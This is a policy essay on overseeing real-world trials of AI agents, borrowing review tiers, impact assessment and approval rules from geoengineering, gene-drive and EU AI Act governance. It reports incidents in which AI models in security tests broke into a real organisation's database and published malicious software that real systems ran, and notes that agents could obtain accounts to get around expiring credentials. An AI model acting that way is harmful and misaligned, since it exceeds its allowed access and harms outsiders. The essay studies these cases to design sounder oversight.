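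In the first study, 413 people rated a hospital director's options for reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average and hanging posters scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored only 2.74. In a later scenario about designing self-driving cars, 11.5 per cent objected to one policy, 19 per cent to the other, and 28 per cent to the experiment.

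Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose that 30 per cent of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. Either a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert alone would draw objections from 30 per cent of diners, but 60 per cent would object to a random choice between the two, even if none of them disliked experiments. The self-driving figures fit this account, because the shares who objected to each policy add up to 30.5 per cent, slightly more than the 28 per cent who objected to the experiment.

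Their reanalysis of seven of the nine scenarios compared the experiment with whichever policy each person liked less. The average ratings were almost equal, at 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less popular policy. The comparison is an estimate because each original participant rated only one option, so the critics had to pair different people's answers. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. For example, the hospital director who ran the experiment appeared to know of two life-saving reminders and to withhold one from each patient for no stated reason.

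The original team then had the same people judge both policies and the experiment, and reported the results in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). In 2023 another group concluded from seven new studies that the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the group's one exact repetition had reproduced the effect, and that its other six studies had changed the original stories. Some people probably object to experiments as such, but how many seems to depend heavily on the story.

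An overseer shouldn't make random assignment a trigger for review, because it adds no harm when both versions are acceptable. However, in the original paper, Meyer and colleagues found that 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, against fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy. Nobody was asked or told in any version of the story, so the word "experiment" may have made readers notice. If so, their complaint is also a reason to review ordinary use more closely.

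### A working definition of a trial

Lin's combination can be adapted to AI. An activity would count as a trial if its operator said it was meant to find out how the system behaves. It would also count, whatever the operator said, if it were on a list, which could include contacting strangers without a customer's request, giving an agent a power it has not had in ordinary use, and running an agent with its normal safeguards off.

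In borderline cases, the overseer can ask whether the operator would run the same copies with the same settings if nobody were going to learn anything from them. A customer would still send an agent to buy printer paper, because the customer wants the paper. Nobody would run the invented firm, since no one has ordered anything. A shop that tries a new greeting on its chatbot would run the chatbot anyway, so only the greeting is being tested.

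The matplotlib operator might honestly have answered yes, because he seems to have wanted the code contributions too. A list that included unsupervised publishing under an agent's own account would still have covered him.

### Numerical limits in solar geoengineering

Once an activity counts as a trial, the overseer has to decide how strict the review should be. Solar geoengineering has the most precise proposals for this, because its researchers can express the size of an experiment in a single unit. They use watts per square metre of radiative forcing, which is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of roughly 4 watts per square metre.

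Parson and Keith propose two thresholds, each averaged over the whole planet and over a year:

- Above about 0.01 watts per square metre, which they suggest is about where the global climate's response becomes barely detectable, governments would forbid experiments for the time being.
- Below about 0.000001 watts per square metre, valuable research could go ahead with only modest extra duties.

The averaging combines an experiment's strength, area and duration. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so an experiment that reflected one watt per square metre would reach the lower limit if it covered 510 square kilometres for a year, or about 186,000 square kilometres for a day. It would reach the upper limit if it covered 5.1 million square kilometres, an area larger than the European Union, for a year.

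The two limits differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the proposal deliberately leaves out experiments between them. Parson and Keith expected few scientists to want experiments of that size, because the results would add little knowledge. They wanted the ban on large experiments to reassure people that small ones would not gradually lead to deployment.

Granger Morgan and Katharine Ricke had suggested something similar in 2010. Their "allowed zone" would let an experiment go ahead if it stayed within agreed limits on its forcing, duration and effect on the ozone layer. With several limits, an experiment would not count as harmless just because it reflected little sunlight. The US National Academies' 2021 report was more restrictive. It advised releasing material outdoors only when models, laboratory work and natural events such as volcanic eruptions could not provide the observation, and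 only in amounts too small to change global temperature detectably.

International bodies have been less exact. The biodiversity convention's 2010 decision exempts "small scale" studies in a "controlled setting" but, as Lin notes, defines neither term. The 2010 ocean fertilisation framework has no lower limit, according to Physics Today's *Geoengineering researchers ponder ethical and regulatory issues* (2013), so a government that follows it has to assess even a tiny study.

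### Whether small experiments need review at all

David Keith had a personal stake in the lower limit. He was planning to release one kilogram of sulphur and 100 kilograms of water from a balloon, and he told Physics Today that this was small enough to go ahead without a specific ethical review. He and Parson disclosed the plan in their paper and said it would proceed only with public funding and official authorisation. Still, the overseer of an AI trial should expect firms to propose limits just above the scale of their own projects.

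Matthew Watson, who led the SPICE project, agreed that the effects of Keith's experiment would be too small to matter to the climate. He still opposed an exemption because he thought the social effects were significant and perhaps impossible to predict. In the same article, he described a 2011 cloud experiment off Monterey, California, that was much larger than SPICE and, he said, had a profound effect on the local climate. Hardly anyone objected to it because few people connected it with geoengineering.

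Watson's example supports both Keith's complaint that the label determines who gets scrutiny and Watson's own view that people care about where research is heading, which no measurement of forcing will show. In *Geoengineering*, Hamilton (2013) criticizes how Parson and Keith frame the problem. He doubts there was a deadlock to end, since he saw no rival camps with well-developed proposals, and he thinks presenting critics as one extreme makes Parson and Keith's plan look like the reasonable middle.

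In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Even for experiments below their lower limit, Parson and Keith want advance notice in a public register, full publication of the results, and compliance with existing safety rules. Watson also wanted registration and openness, along with a review of each proposal's scale and possible harm. They mainly disagree about whether anyone should have the power to stop a small experiment before it starts.

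Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering project had no agreed rules for deciding whether its experiment needed review. The university set up an independent advisory committee in 2019 and announced in March 2024 that it had cancelled the experiment. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the committee, concludes that setting standard or centralised rules in advance can lessen tensions. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one cancelled project and the committee members were judging a process they had run. But their experience is a good reason to decide what counts as a small AI trial before a contentious proposal arrives.

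### Measures for AI trials

AI trials have no measure comparable to radiative forcing. An overseer can choose among several substitutes, but each gives badly wrong results in some cases.

The most obvious criterion is the number of people a trial reaches. This would rightly put the invented firm's trial under strict review. But it would put a new chatbot greeting shown to a million customers under even stricter review, and it would let the matplotlib agent through because its post was about one man.

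An operator can calculate a trial's copy-days, the number of copies multiplied by the number of days, in advance. But this total doesn't reliably predict how many people the trial will bother. AI Village's week of kindness annoyed many people with ten agents over five days, or 50 copy-days, which AI Digest logs as only 19 agent hours. The invented trial would use 6,000 copy-days, 120 times as many, but 200 copies could also spend a month reading public weather reports without bothering anyone.

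Permissions are more informative. An agent that can only read is usually safer than one that can write files, spend money or contact people. The operator also has to set permissions before the trial starts, so a reviewer can check them. But they aren't enough to decide whether a trial needs review, because reading can do damage too. If 200 agents repeatedly loaded every page of a small charity's website, they might knock it offline. An agent can also extend its own permissions. Willison observes that taking away the AI Village agents' email accounts might not have been enough, since an agent with a browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent could obtain as well as what the operator has given it.

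A model's capability matters most when a trial could go seriously wrong, for instance by breaking into computers, but it is a poor measure of everyday harm. The matplotlib operator switched between models from several companies. His written instructions told the agent in plain English to hold strong opinions and not to back down, and they contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A threshold based on capability would also require a full review for using the most capable system to sort a library's catalogue.

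Switching off safeguards is a clear warning sign, and a rule requiring review whenever this happens would have covered the AI Security Institute's live-internet evaluation. But nobody appears to have disabled any safeguards for the AI Village emails, because the models' normal ones allowed polite messages to strangers. The rule could also cover harmless work, such as a translation test in which researchers turn off a swear-word filter.

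It is best to start with a system's permissions, because they determine what kinds of harm are possible. A trial can then move into stricter review if it reaches many people or has weak safeguards, and the system's capability matters more as its permissions grow. Each trial should get the strictest review that any one of these measures warrants. If reviewers averaged the measures, an agent with access to patients' files could avoid strict review because only one copy was running.

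### Three tiers, with the invented trial placed

The table puts this into practice. Its tiers and numbers are illustrations made up for the purchasing example, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Tier | Trials that belong there | Review before the start | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The agent only reads public pages, at about the pace of a human visitor, or a firm makes a minor change for its own customers. Normal safeguards stay on. | The operator records the plan and names a responsible person. | A new chatbot greeting |
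| Short review | The agent sends or publishes at most 500 messages that a person reads first, or at most 20 that nobody reads first. Nobody gets a second message without replying. A person approves any spending. | Someone outside the project checks the plan and the permissions. | The single app submitted to Apple's store |
| Full review | The trial exceeds any limit above, gives the agent other people's private data, or switches off safeguards that protect outsiders while the agent can reach them. | Independent reviewers examine the possible effects and set conditions. | The invented purchasing trial |

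The limit is 500 because one employee, spending a minute on each message, could check that many in a little over eight hours, or about a day's work. The limit of 20 is more arbitrary. It allows a small test in which the agent has to act alone, although even one unread message could do harm.

The invented trial belongs in the top tier. Its 200 copies would exceed the limit of 20 unread messages before most of them had written to anyone, and its total would be 600 times the higher limit. The firm could get a short review instead by running ten copies for one day, having an employee read all 500 messages, and sending no supplier more than one. That would probably show whether suppliers understand the messages, but not what happens when 200 agents compete for the same stock.

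A firm could also divide the full trial into 600 small ones, so the overseer should add together all of a firm's trials of the same agent over a year. This would also address part of Lin's worry about cumulative effects, but not the case where ten competitors each send 500 messages to the same suppliers. A shared register would at least let someone notice that.

An AI scheme needs rules for mid-sized trials, which Parson and Keith left out, because AI developers have commercial reasons to run trials of every size. Trials will move up through the middle tier as firms run more copies of a system or give it more powers. The AI Security Institute has admitted that it revisited an old risk judgement too late. An overseer can guard against the same mistake by reassessing a trial's tier whenever the model, the permissions or the safeguards change.

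## Assessing effects and reversibility before a trial

Assigning the invented purchasing trial to full review only determines how closely an assessor will examine it. The assessor still has to determine whether the trial is necessary, whom it could affect, how much it could harm them, and which effects are reversible. Necessity comes first because even small harms to strangers aren't justified if a simulation could replace the trial.

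### Whether the trial is necessary

Scientists who want to fertilise a patch of ocean must explain why they could not reasonably get the same results another way. This requirement comes from the London Convention and London Protocol's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010).

In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni propose a fuller test for small outdoor experiments, requiring each to be rigorous, safe, useful and transparent. To judge usefulness, they begin with a risk register, which ranks uncertainties by how likely scientists are to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be. They warn against relying on the register alone, because it contains only uncertainties that somebody has thought of.

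O'Loughlin and Visioni give the example of releasing a small amount of a material such as calcium carbonate to see how it affects ozone. This experiment ranks high because scientists know little about the effect and a mistake could be serious. They would still want to know whether a laboratory chamber could answer the question reliably and whether climate modellers would use the result. Dropping sulphate onto sea clouds ranks low because the results would change little and scientists could also study the process by observing small volcanic eruptions.

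An overseer of an AI trial can likewise ask what finding would make the firm change or withdraw its agent. If no finding would, the trial would expose strangers to possible harm for information that nobody intends to use. A trial without proper records has the same defect. O'Loughlin and Visioni mention Make Sunsets, a company that sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons but collects no data.

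*Start research on climate engineering* (Long, Loy and Morgan, 2015) gives research funders a checklist covering value, risk, transparency, vested interests and legal requirements. Long, Loy and Morgan think the SPICE balloon test offered little value, because its hose would have hung lower than geoengineering requires. This seems a little harsh, since the engineers wanted to see how the hose behaved in the wind. But O'Loughlin and Visioni would probably class SPICE as a feasibility test, which shows whether equipment works, rather than an experiment that reduces uncertainty in climate models. They accept that feasibility tests can be useful, but their criteria don't justify running one. If the invented firm mainly wants to show investors that 200 agents can run at once, it can run them among people who have agreed to take part.

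The firm probably has several questions, and most of them don't require strangers:

- Do the agents write clear and accurate messages? They can write to a simulated mailbox that the firm's staff read.
- Do all 200 copies choose the same suppliers? The firm can give them a replica of the supplier listings and count their choices without sending anything.
- Can an agent negotiate with a real salesperson? The firm can pay some suppliers to take part.
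- How do suppliers respond to an agent they weren't expecting? Consenting partners can't answer this, because they know about the test.

The firm doesn't need to send 300,000 messages to answer even the last question. If it chose recipients at random and they responded independently, about 1,070 messages would be enough to estimate the reply rate to within three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Sending all 300,000 would narrow the margin to about 0.2 of a point, but the extra precision is unlikely to change any decision about the product. The firm could argue that only a large trial reveals rare faults, and evidence from the 2026 incidents partly supports this.

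### The framework for ocean trials

If a trial is necessary, the assessor next has to predict its effects. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol set out a procedure for this in 2010. The last column of the table lists a suggested counterpart to each step for trials involving an AI agent.

| Step | For an ocean trial | For an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial assessment | Check that the project is real science: it needs fieldwork, earns no direct profit, undergoes peer review and will publish its results | Check necessity, get outsiders to review the design and agree what the firm will publish |
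| Problem formulation | State the place, amount, timing and funders, what needs protection and what the researchers expect to happen | State the model, permissions, safeguards and running time, and predict the effects on outsiders |
| Site selection and description | Choose a suitable site away from sensitive areas and record its normal condition | Choose the recipients, exclude sensitive ones such as hospitals, and record how much similar mail the rest already get |
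| Exposure assessment | Work out where the added substance will go | Work out whom the agent could reach |
| Effects assessment | Work out what the substance will do, soon and later | Work out what contact with the agent will cost people |
| Risk characterisation | Combine the size and likelihood of each effect, and state the uncertainties | The same |
| Risk management | Reduce the risks, plan the monitoring, and prepare for the prediction to be wrong | The same, with a tested way to halt every copy |
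| Decision | Approve for a fixed period and region, ask for changes, or refuse | Approve for a fixed period and set of permissions, ask for changes, or refuse |
| Results of monitoring | Report the effects and, if necessary, change or revoke the approval | The same |

Most of this carries over well to AI trials, especially the written prediction (the framework's "impact hypothesis"). The invented firm might predict that fewer than one recipient in 100 will complain, that nobody will receive more than two messages, and that no agent will write to anyone outside an agreed list. Monitors can check each of these. The firm also has to say beforehand what it will do if a prediction turns out to be wrong, which may include stopping the trial.

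Ocean researchers must not gain financially from an experiment or its outcomes, although they may later earn money from patented technology. This rule wouldn't work for AI trials, because almost any company testing its own product would break it. Long and colleagues suggest having a second team confirm the first team's research or find errors in it. This is a weaker protection, but companies could comply with it.

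Exposure assessment is the hardest step to adapt, because an agent's effects, unlike those of iron, don't follow from a dose. The assessor therefore needs estimates of both the agent's typical behaviour and the worst outcome its permissions would allow. The firm can measure typical behaviour in closed runs and use it to predict everyday harms. The assessor should use the worst outcome to judge severe harms. A control outside the agent can rule some of those out. For example, a mail server can reject every address not on an approved list, whatever the agent writes.

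### Phased testing of modified organisms

Biologists have a similar problem with genetically modified organisms, which can breed after release. The European Union's 2001 directive addresses this with a "step by step" principle. Researchers loosen containment and enlarge releases gradually, taking each step only if evidence from earlier ones shows that people and the environment will remain protected.

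The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) turns the principle into five phases for research on gene drives:

- **Phase 0, preparation:** researchers set the thresholds for success and plan how to contain the organism.
- **Phase 1, laboratory work:** they study the organism in closed rooms and small cages.
- **Phase 2, restricted field research:** they use large outdoor cages or isolated places such as islands.
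- **Phase 3, staged release:** they carry out a series of releases in the open.
- **Phase 4, surveillance:** they watch for lasting effects and unexpected changes.

Setting thresholds in phase 0 prevents researchers from relaxing them later to suit disappointing results. In the committee's hypothetical example, one threshold is less than 1 per cent interbreeding with related species over ten generations. The invented firm might similarly require that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated messages contain a made-up fact before any agent writes to a real business.

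The committee also distinguishes containment, which means physical barriers, from confinement, which means conditions that stop an organism from persisting if it gets out. Insects that depend on a nutrient missing from the local environment are confined even if their cage breaks. For an AI agent, a sandbox is containment, and passwords that expire each evening are a kind of confinement. An overseer can ask for both, though a capable agent might get around the expiry by obtaining other accounts.

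The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends similar phases but makes an exception for gene drives designed to persist and spread widely. After the laboratory phase, separate stages may be impossible, and testing may be a series of expanding releases. This makes laboratory safety tests and a thorough risk assessment before any outdoor work especially important. Nobody had tested gene-drive mosquitoes in the field when the guidance appeared. The National Academies' *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016) called for more laboratory work and highly controlled field trials before release.

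A trial in which the agent only sends messages fits the phased approach, because the operator can stop the messages at the end of any stage. But if an agent publishes software or a damaging post, other people can copy it after the agent has stopped, so the operator may lose control at the first release, as with a spreading gene drive. For such actions, most of the safety evidence has to come from closed tests.

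The committee also wanted a robust ecological risk assessment before approval of each field test or release, not just one general assessment of the technology, according to ASU News' *New report calls for more research and robust assessment of gene drives* (2016). An overseer of AI trials should likewise not accept an assessment of an earlier agent as evidence about a new one.

### People nobody meant to reach

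Under the ocean framework, researchers must map a "region of potential impact", the whole area where they expect detectable changes. It can be much larger than the patch they fertilise, because the patch drifts and plankton in it may use up nutrients that ecosystems downstream need. For an AI trial, the equivalent map has to include anyone the agent could reach by mistake.

Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, failed to assess the effects and reversibility of their tests before the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Irregular builds exercises that measure how well AI models can break into computers. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the models did have access. An assessor relying on those instructions would have concluded that the tests couldn't affect third parties.

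One exercise involved an invented company. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually checks such names against real businesses and websites, but missed a little-known domain with the same name. In four runs, Anthropic's model attacked the real organisation and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Other Irregular customers' models also targeted the domain.

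In another exercise, a model published malicious software in a public library from which programmers download code. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, which lost credentials as a result. Anthropic says the model had no information about this company.

People made the underlying mistakes before any model started work, so a better assessment could have caught them. For example, someone could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test machines. Anthropic lists validating every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

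Irregular now wants to recheck exercises before each run, because people constantly register new domains. Giving invented companies web addresses ending in ".test" would be even safer, because internet standards reserve that ending so that nobody can register such addresses publicly. The ending might reveal to a model that it is in a test, but that would have mattered little here, since Anthropic had already told its models they were in one.

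Irregular also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic exercise, because real attackers use the internet. That may be true of some exercises, but it doesn't excuse unintended access, and a tester who wants access for realism still has to assess who the AI system might reach through it.

The incidents were rare. Irregular reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If the companies' own counts are roughly right, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

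This supports the invented firm's argument that large trials reveal rare faults. However, if one message in 10,000 did serious harm, the firm's 300,000 messages would seriously harm about 30 recipients. The firm should first look for such faults in closed runs, where they wouldn't harm outsiders. Some checks need to be run only once. For example, a single connection test could have shown that Anthropic's models had internet access.

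For the purchasing trial, the list of affected people should include anyone whose address an agent guesses wrongly, as happened with AI Village's emails, and businesses whose names resemble a supplier's, as well as the suppliers the firm has in mind. The suppliers' other customers may wait longer for a quotation or lose stock that a supplier has set aside for an agent. These customers would never appear in the firm's records, so the assessor has to think of them beforehand.

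### Costs to each person and in total

The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol offer a standard risk matrix that combines an effect's probability with its severity. If the consequences are negligible, the risk is "very low" at every probability. An assessor who considers a single unwanted email would probably call its consequences negligible, and could then rate the whole purchasing trial very low risk.

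According to the same framework, weak effects that are widespread and prolonged may add up to more harm than a strong effect that is brief and contained. To avoid this mistake, the assessor should complete the matrix twice, once for the worst-affected person and once for everyone together.

If each message in the purchasing trial takes a business three minutes, a minute more than the earlier estimate to allow for checking stock or writing a short reply, then 300,000 messages take a total of 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work. If an employee's time costs $30 an hour, other businesses would contribute $450,000 worth of work to the firm's trial. Each additional minute per message adds 5,000 hours, so the firm should first measure how long some consenting suppliers take.

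A total doesn't show how the lost time is distributed. If 15,000 hours are spread evenly over 300,000 businesses, each business loses three minutes, but if the agents all favour the same 1,000 suppliers, each of those suppliers loses 15 hours.

The assessor also needs a baseline. Long and colleagues recommend comparing an experiment's impacts with those of common activities, such as flying aircraft in the stratosphere. For the purchasing trial, the natural baseline is the unsolicited mail that suppliers already get. One more message hardly matters to a supplier who receives 200 a day, but any new sender could make the same argument, and a hundred of them would matter a great deal. This is why the ocean framework requires assessors to consider other activities in the same water.

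The World Health Organization compares a trial with the alternatives, including the harm from doing nothing. This makes sense for mosquito trials, because a community that accepts some risk from a trial may get less malaria if the method works. The comparison does much less to justify the invented firm's trial if the agents have no budget, because suppliers then gain nothing from it.

### Whether anyone can undo the effects

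The assessor can judge whether an effect is reversible by asking whether anyone can find it, stop it and undo it, and who pays.

| Effect | Can someone find it? | Can someone stop it? | Can someone undo it? | Who pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sent message | Yes, if the sender keeps a log | Only before it goes out | A correction can fix a mistake but can't give back the reader's time | The recipient, unless the sender has agreed to |
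| Installed software | Only if someone knows to look for it | The host can withdraw it, but installed copies may keep running | Each owner must remove it and replace exposed passwords | Usually the owners at first |
| A changed opinion | Perhaps, by asking people before and after | The operator can end the conversations, but people may repeat what they heard | A correction may not restore the earlier opinion | Often nobody, because the loss is hard to price |
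| A released organism | Usually, with traps or genetic markers | Yes, if the strain dies out by itself, but perhaps not if it can persist | Perhaps not | It depends on the permit and the law |

The questions need separate answers. Removing the malicious package from the library, for example, did not help the systems that had already run it. Finding a problem can also take much longer than stopping it. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest intrusion, but it halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and contacted the affected organisations four days later.

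Changed opinions are hard to reverse. If an agent persuades a supplier that a competitor is unreliable, the supplier may not remember where the idea came from. The firm could search its logs for the false statement and send a correction, but it couldn't check whether the supplier believed the correction. Preventing agents from making claims about named competitors would be more dependable than correcting them afterwards.

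The European Union acknowledges in its directive that the effects of releasing modified organisms may be irreversible. Biologists have proposed reversing a gene drive with a second one that would restore the original gene, but the National Academies noted in 2016 that researchers had shown this only in the laboratory. The second drive would still leave gene-editing components in the organism's DNA, and any ecological damage might remain. The Academies' committee wanted monitoring in place before a release, because a drive could spread quickly.

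An overseer should treat an AI firm's plan for repairing harm with similar caution. The invented firm may intend to cancel mistaken orders and send corrections, but it should rehearse both with consenting suppliers before relying on them. A rehearsal would also show how much work these corrections cause.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act also requires the developer to ensure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This works reasonably well for software that ranks job applications, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking and reconsider a rejected candidate if the job is still open.

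The condition is much less useful for agents because it depends on a person being able to step in between a system's output and its effect. When an agent sends an email, the output is already an action, and the recipient has to spend time on the message even to disregard it. A better condition would require the operator to be able to find, stop and repair the consequences of an agent's actions, with money set aside to do so.

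Long and colleagues advise researchers to avoid ideas that would permanently alter the environment. Applied literally to AI, this advice would prohibit every email, because the time someone spends reading it can't be recovered. An overseer can accept slight permanent harms if the firm limits their total. The firm should remove any permission that makes severe permanent harm possible.

For the invented trial, that means preventing the agents from publishing software, opening private files or committing to orders, and letting them write only to suppliers on a checked list. The firm could then answer its remaining question with about 1,070 messages. At three minutes each, these would take about 54 hours of other people's time instead of 15,000.

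## Who approves a trial, and on what terms

Even if the invented firm accepts the smaller design and asks to send about 1,070 messages instead of 300,000, someone still has to decide whether to allow the trial. A good approver has nothing to gain from approving or refusing, understands the system, decides while the answer is still useful, and can halt the trial if it goes wrong. No existing body meets all four criteria well, and the people who understand an AI system best usually want the trial to happen.

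### Developers who approve their own trials

Today, the developer usually approves a trial. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the company's leadership decides how to respond. This procedure is designed mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release, not whether a supplier should have to read a test message. Smaller projects may have no formal procedure. Kapoor and colleagues set their own limits for the App Store experiment, and AI Village's staff decided for themselves when the thank-you emails had to stop.

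Self-approval has advantages because the developer knows what its agent can do, can approve a plan in an afternoon, and can shut the agent down. But any delay hurts the people deciding, while much of the harm from a bad decision falls on strangers.

An outside evaluator can normally provide independent review. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could not do so for its live-internet evaluation in July 2026, because it was judging the risks of its own experiment. A government tester has no product to sell, but it still wants results. The person who designs a live trial should therefore not approve it. An institute like AISI could ask a counterpart abroad, or a regulator with no use for the results, to review its live trials.

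Evaluators also depend on developers for access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. Later that month, according to Politico's unnamed sources, the White House asked both companies to withhold further models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. An evaluator with no legal right to see a system can give useful advice, but it can't approve trials, because a developer can choose not to submit the system.

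### Research ethics boards

University researchers who experiment on people normally need approval from a research ethics board. In the United States, the federal Common Rule requires each board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A board can refuse a study or demand changes. It can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm to participants, which is more power than most reviewers of AI trials have.

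The Common Rule protects "human subjects", roughly, living people about whom a researcher collects information. A sales clerk who tells an agent the price of printer paper gives information about the paper, so a board could reasonably conclude that the study has no human subjects.

In 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether the maintainers would notice. The researchers reported that their ethics board had decided the study was not human research. The maintainers had not agreed to the test and resented spending their time on it. In 2021, one of the leading maintainers barred contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

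Boards also have to disregard distant consequences. Under the federal rules (45 CFR 46.111), they must weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This sensibly protects researchers, since otherwise a board could block a study because its members disliked the likely findings. But an American board would have had to ignore the main objection to the SPICE balloon, which was about what the hose might lead to. The restriction matters less for the invented purchasing trial because suppliers lose time immediately, but they may not count as subjects.

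The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research, but a company that pays for its own AI trial generally doesn't have to consult a review board.

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to deal with risks that ethics boards do not consider. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and society review*. Researchers seeking money from a large AI grant programme had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. They then worked through this statement with a panel of academics from several disciplines, and received no money until they had finished.

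All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs from 37 to 77 per cent. The survey shows that the process was tolerable and led many researchers to reconsider their projects, but it doesn't show that the projects did less harm as a result.

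The panel's power came from its say over funding, so it was strongest before the work began. A company could likewise make a trial's budget depend on a panel's agreement, but someone would still need the power to intervene once the agents were running.

### Independent committees

An organisation can also recruit a committee for a particular experiment. SPICE's advisory panel consisted of academics and one representative of a campaigning or charitable organisation. Harvard's SCoPEx committee played a similar role from 2019.

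In 2021, the SCoPEx team wanted to test its balloon equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. The committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public. Harvard agreed, and the flight never took place.

Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in 2024, citing technical issues and problems with public engagement, according to Jinnah and Dove's *Solar radiation management* (2025). Sikina Jinnah had served on the committee, so the account is partly an insider's. Before the cancellation, the committee had produced a framework for judging single experiments on engineering and safety, scientific merit, financial transparency, legal compliance and engagement with society.

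The SCoPEx committee's members called their own method, governing one experiment at a time, "extremely challenging" and wanted it used only where no standard, central system exists. They had to write the rules for a project that already had a design and a team waiting to fly, which probably made every new requirement look like a judgement on that team.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, tried to settle more of the rules in advance. In 2025 it announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of which could include small outdoor experiments. Its rules, published that year, require a team to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before working outdoors. An independent committee chaired by the climate scientist Piers Forster oversees the programme and advises ARIA, but ARIA makes the final decision,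 so it both funds and approves the experiments. The committee can't block a bad decision, though its oversight makes one more embarrassing for ARIA.

A firm could set up a committee for an AI trial within weeks, but its value would depend on the contract. Members should receive the same fee whether they approve or refuse the trial, and the firm shouldn't be able to dismiss them while it is running. They also need the power to stop the trial themselves, which the Harvard and ARIA committees lacked. The simplest way to provide this is to give the committee control of the agents' email accounts, so that any member can block further messages without the firm's agreement.

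### Test plans under the EU's AI Act

A public authority can impose conditions on a firm that would never volunteer for a committee. Article 60 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox:

1. **Plan:** the developer describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits this plan to the market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator. It also registers the test in an EU database.
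2. **Approval:** the authority has 30 days to reply. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, silence then counts as approval unless national law requires an express decision.
3. **Time limit:** the test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The developer can add another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.
4. **Inspection:** the authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning, on site or remotely. It can require changes, or suspend or end the test.
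5. **Incidents:** the developer must report serious incidents and either fix the problem immediately or stop testing.

Participants must also normally give informed consent under Article 61.

Approval by silence is the weakest part of this procedure. The EU's directive on modified organisms gives an authority 90 days to decide on a field trial, but silence never counts as consent, so the trial waits if the authority is overworked. Under Article 60, however, the AI test can begin even if nobody has read the plan. That may be tolerable for software that ranks 40 job applicants, since an inspector can still step in later. The same rule would be much riskier for the invented firm's original plan, because 200 agents could send all 300,000 messages in the 30 days before a late inspection.

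The time limit would also do little to restrain agents. At the invented firm's rate of 10,000 messages a day, a six-month test would allow about 1.8 million messages, and the extension would double that. An approval for an agent should therefore cap the number of actions as well as the number of days.

### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

In July 2026 the European Union extended Article 60, which had applied only to the uses listed in Annex III, to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on medical devices. The same amendments added Article 60a for a separate group of products that includes vehicles, aircraft and machinery.

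Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A state that does must adopt its own framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The developer and the authority must also agree on the test plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. In this respect, Article 60a is stricter than Article 60.

Article 60a is looser in another respect, because it imports most of Article 60's conditions but omits the requirement that people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The omission is understandable, because nobody can reverse a collision, but it leaves national authorities to decide what should replace that condition for machines that can injure people. The frameworks must at least ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

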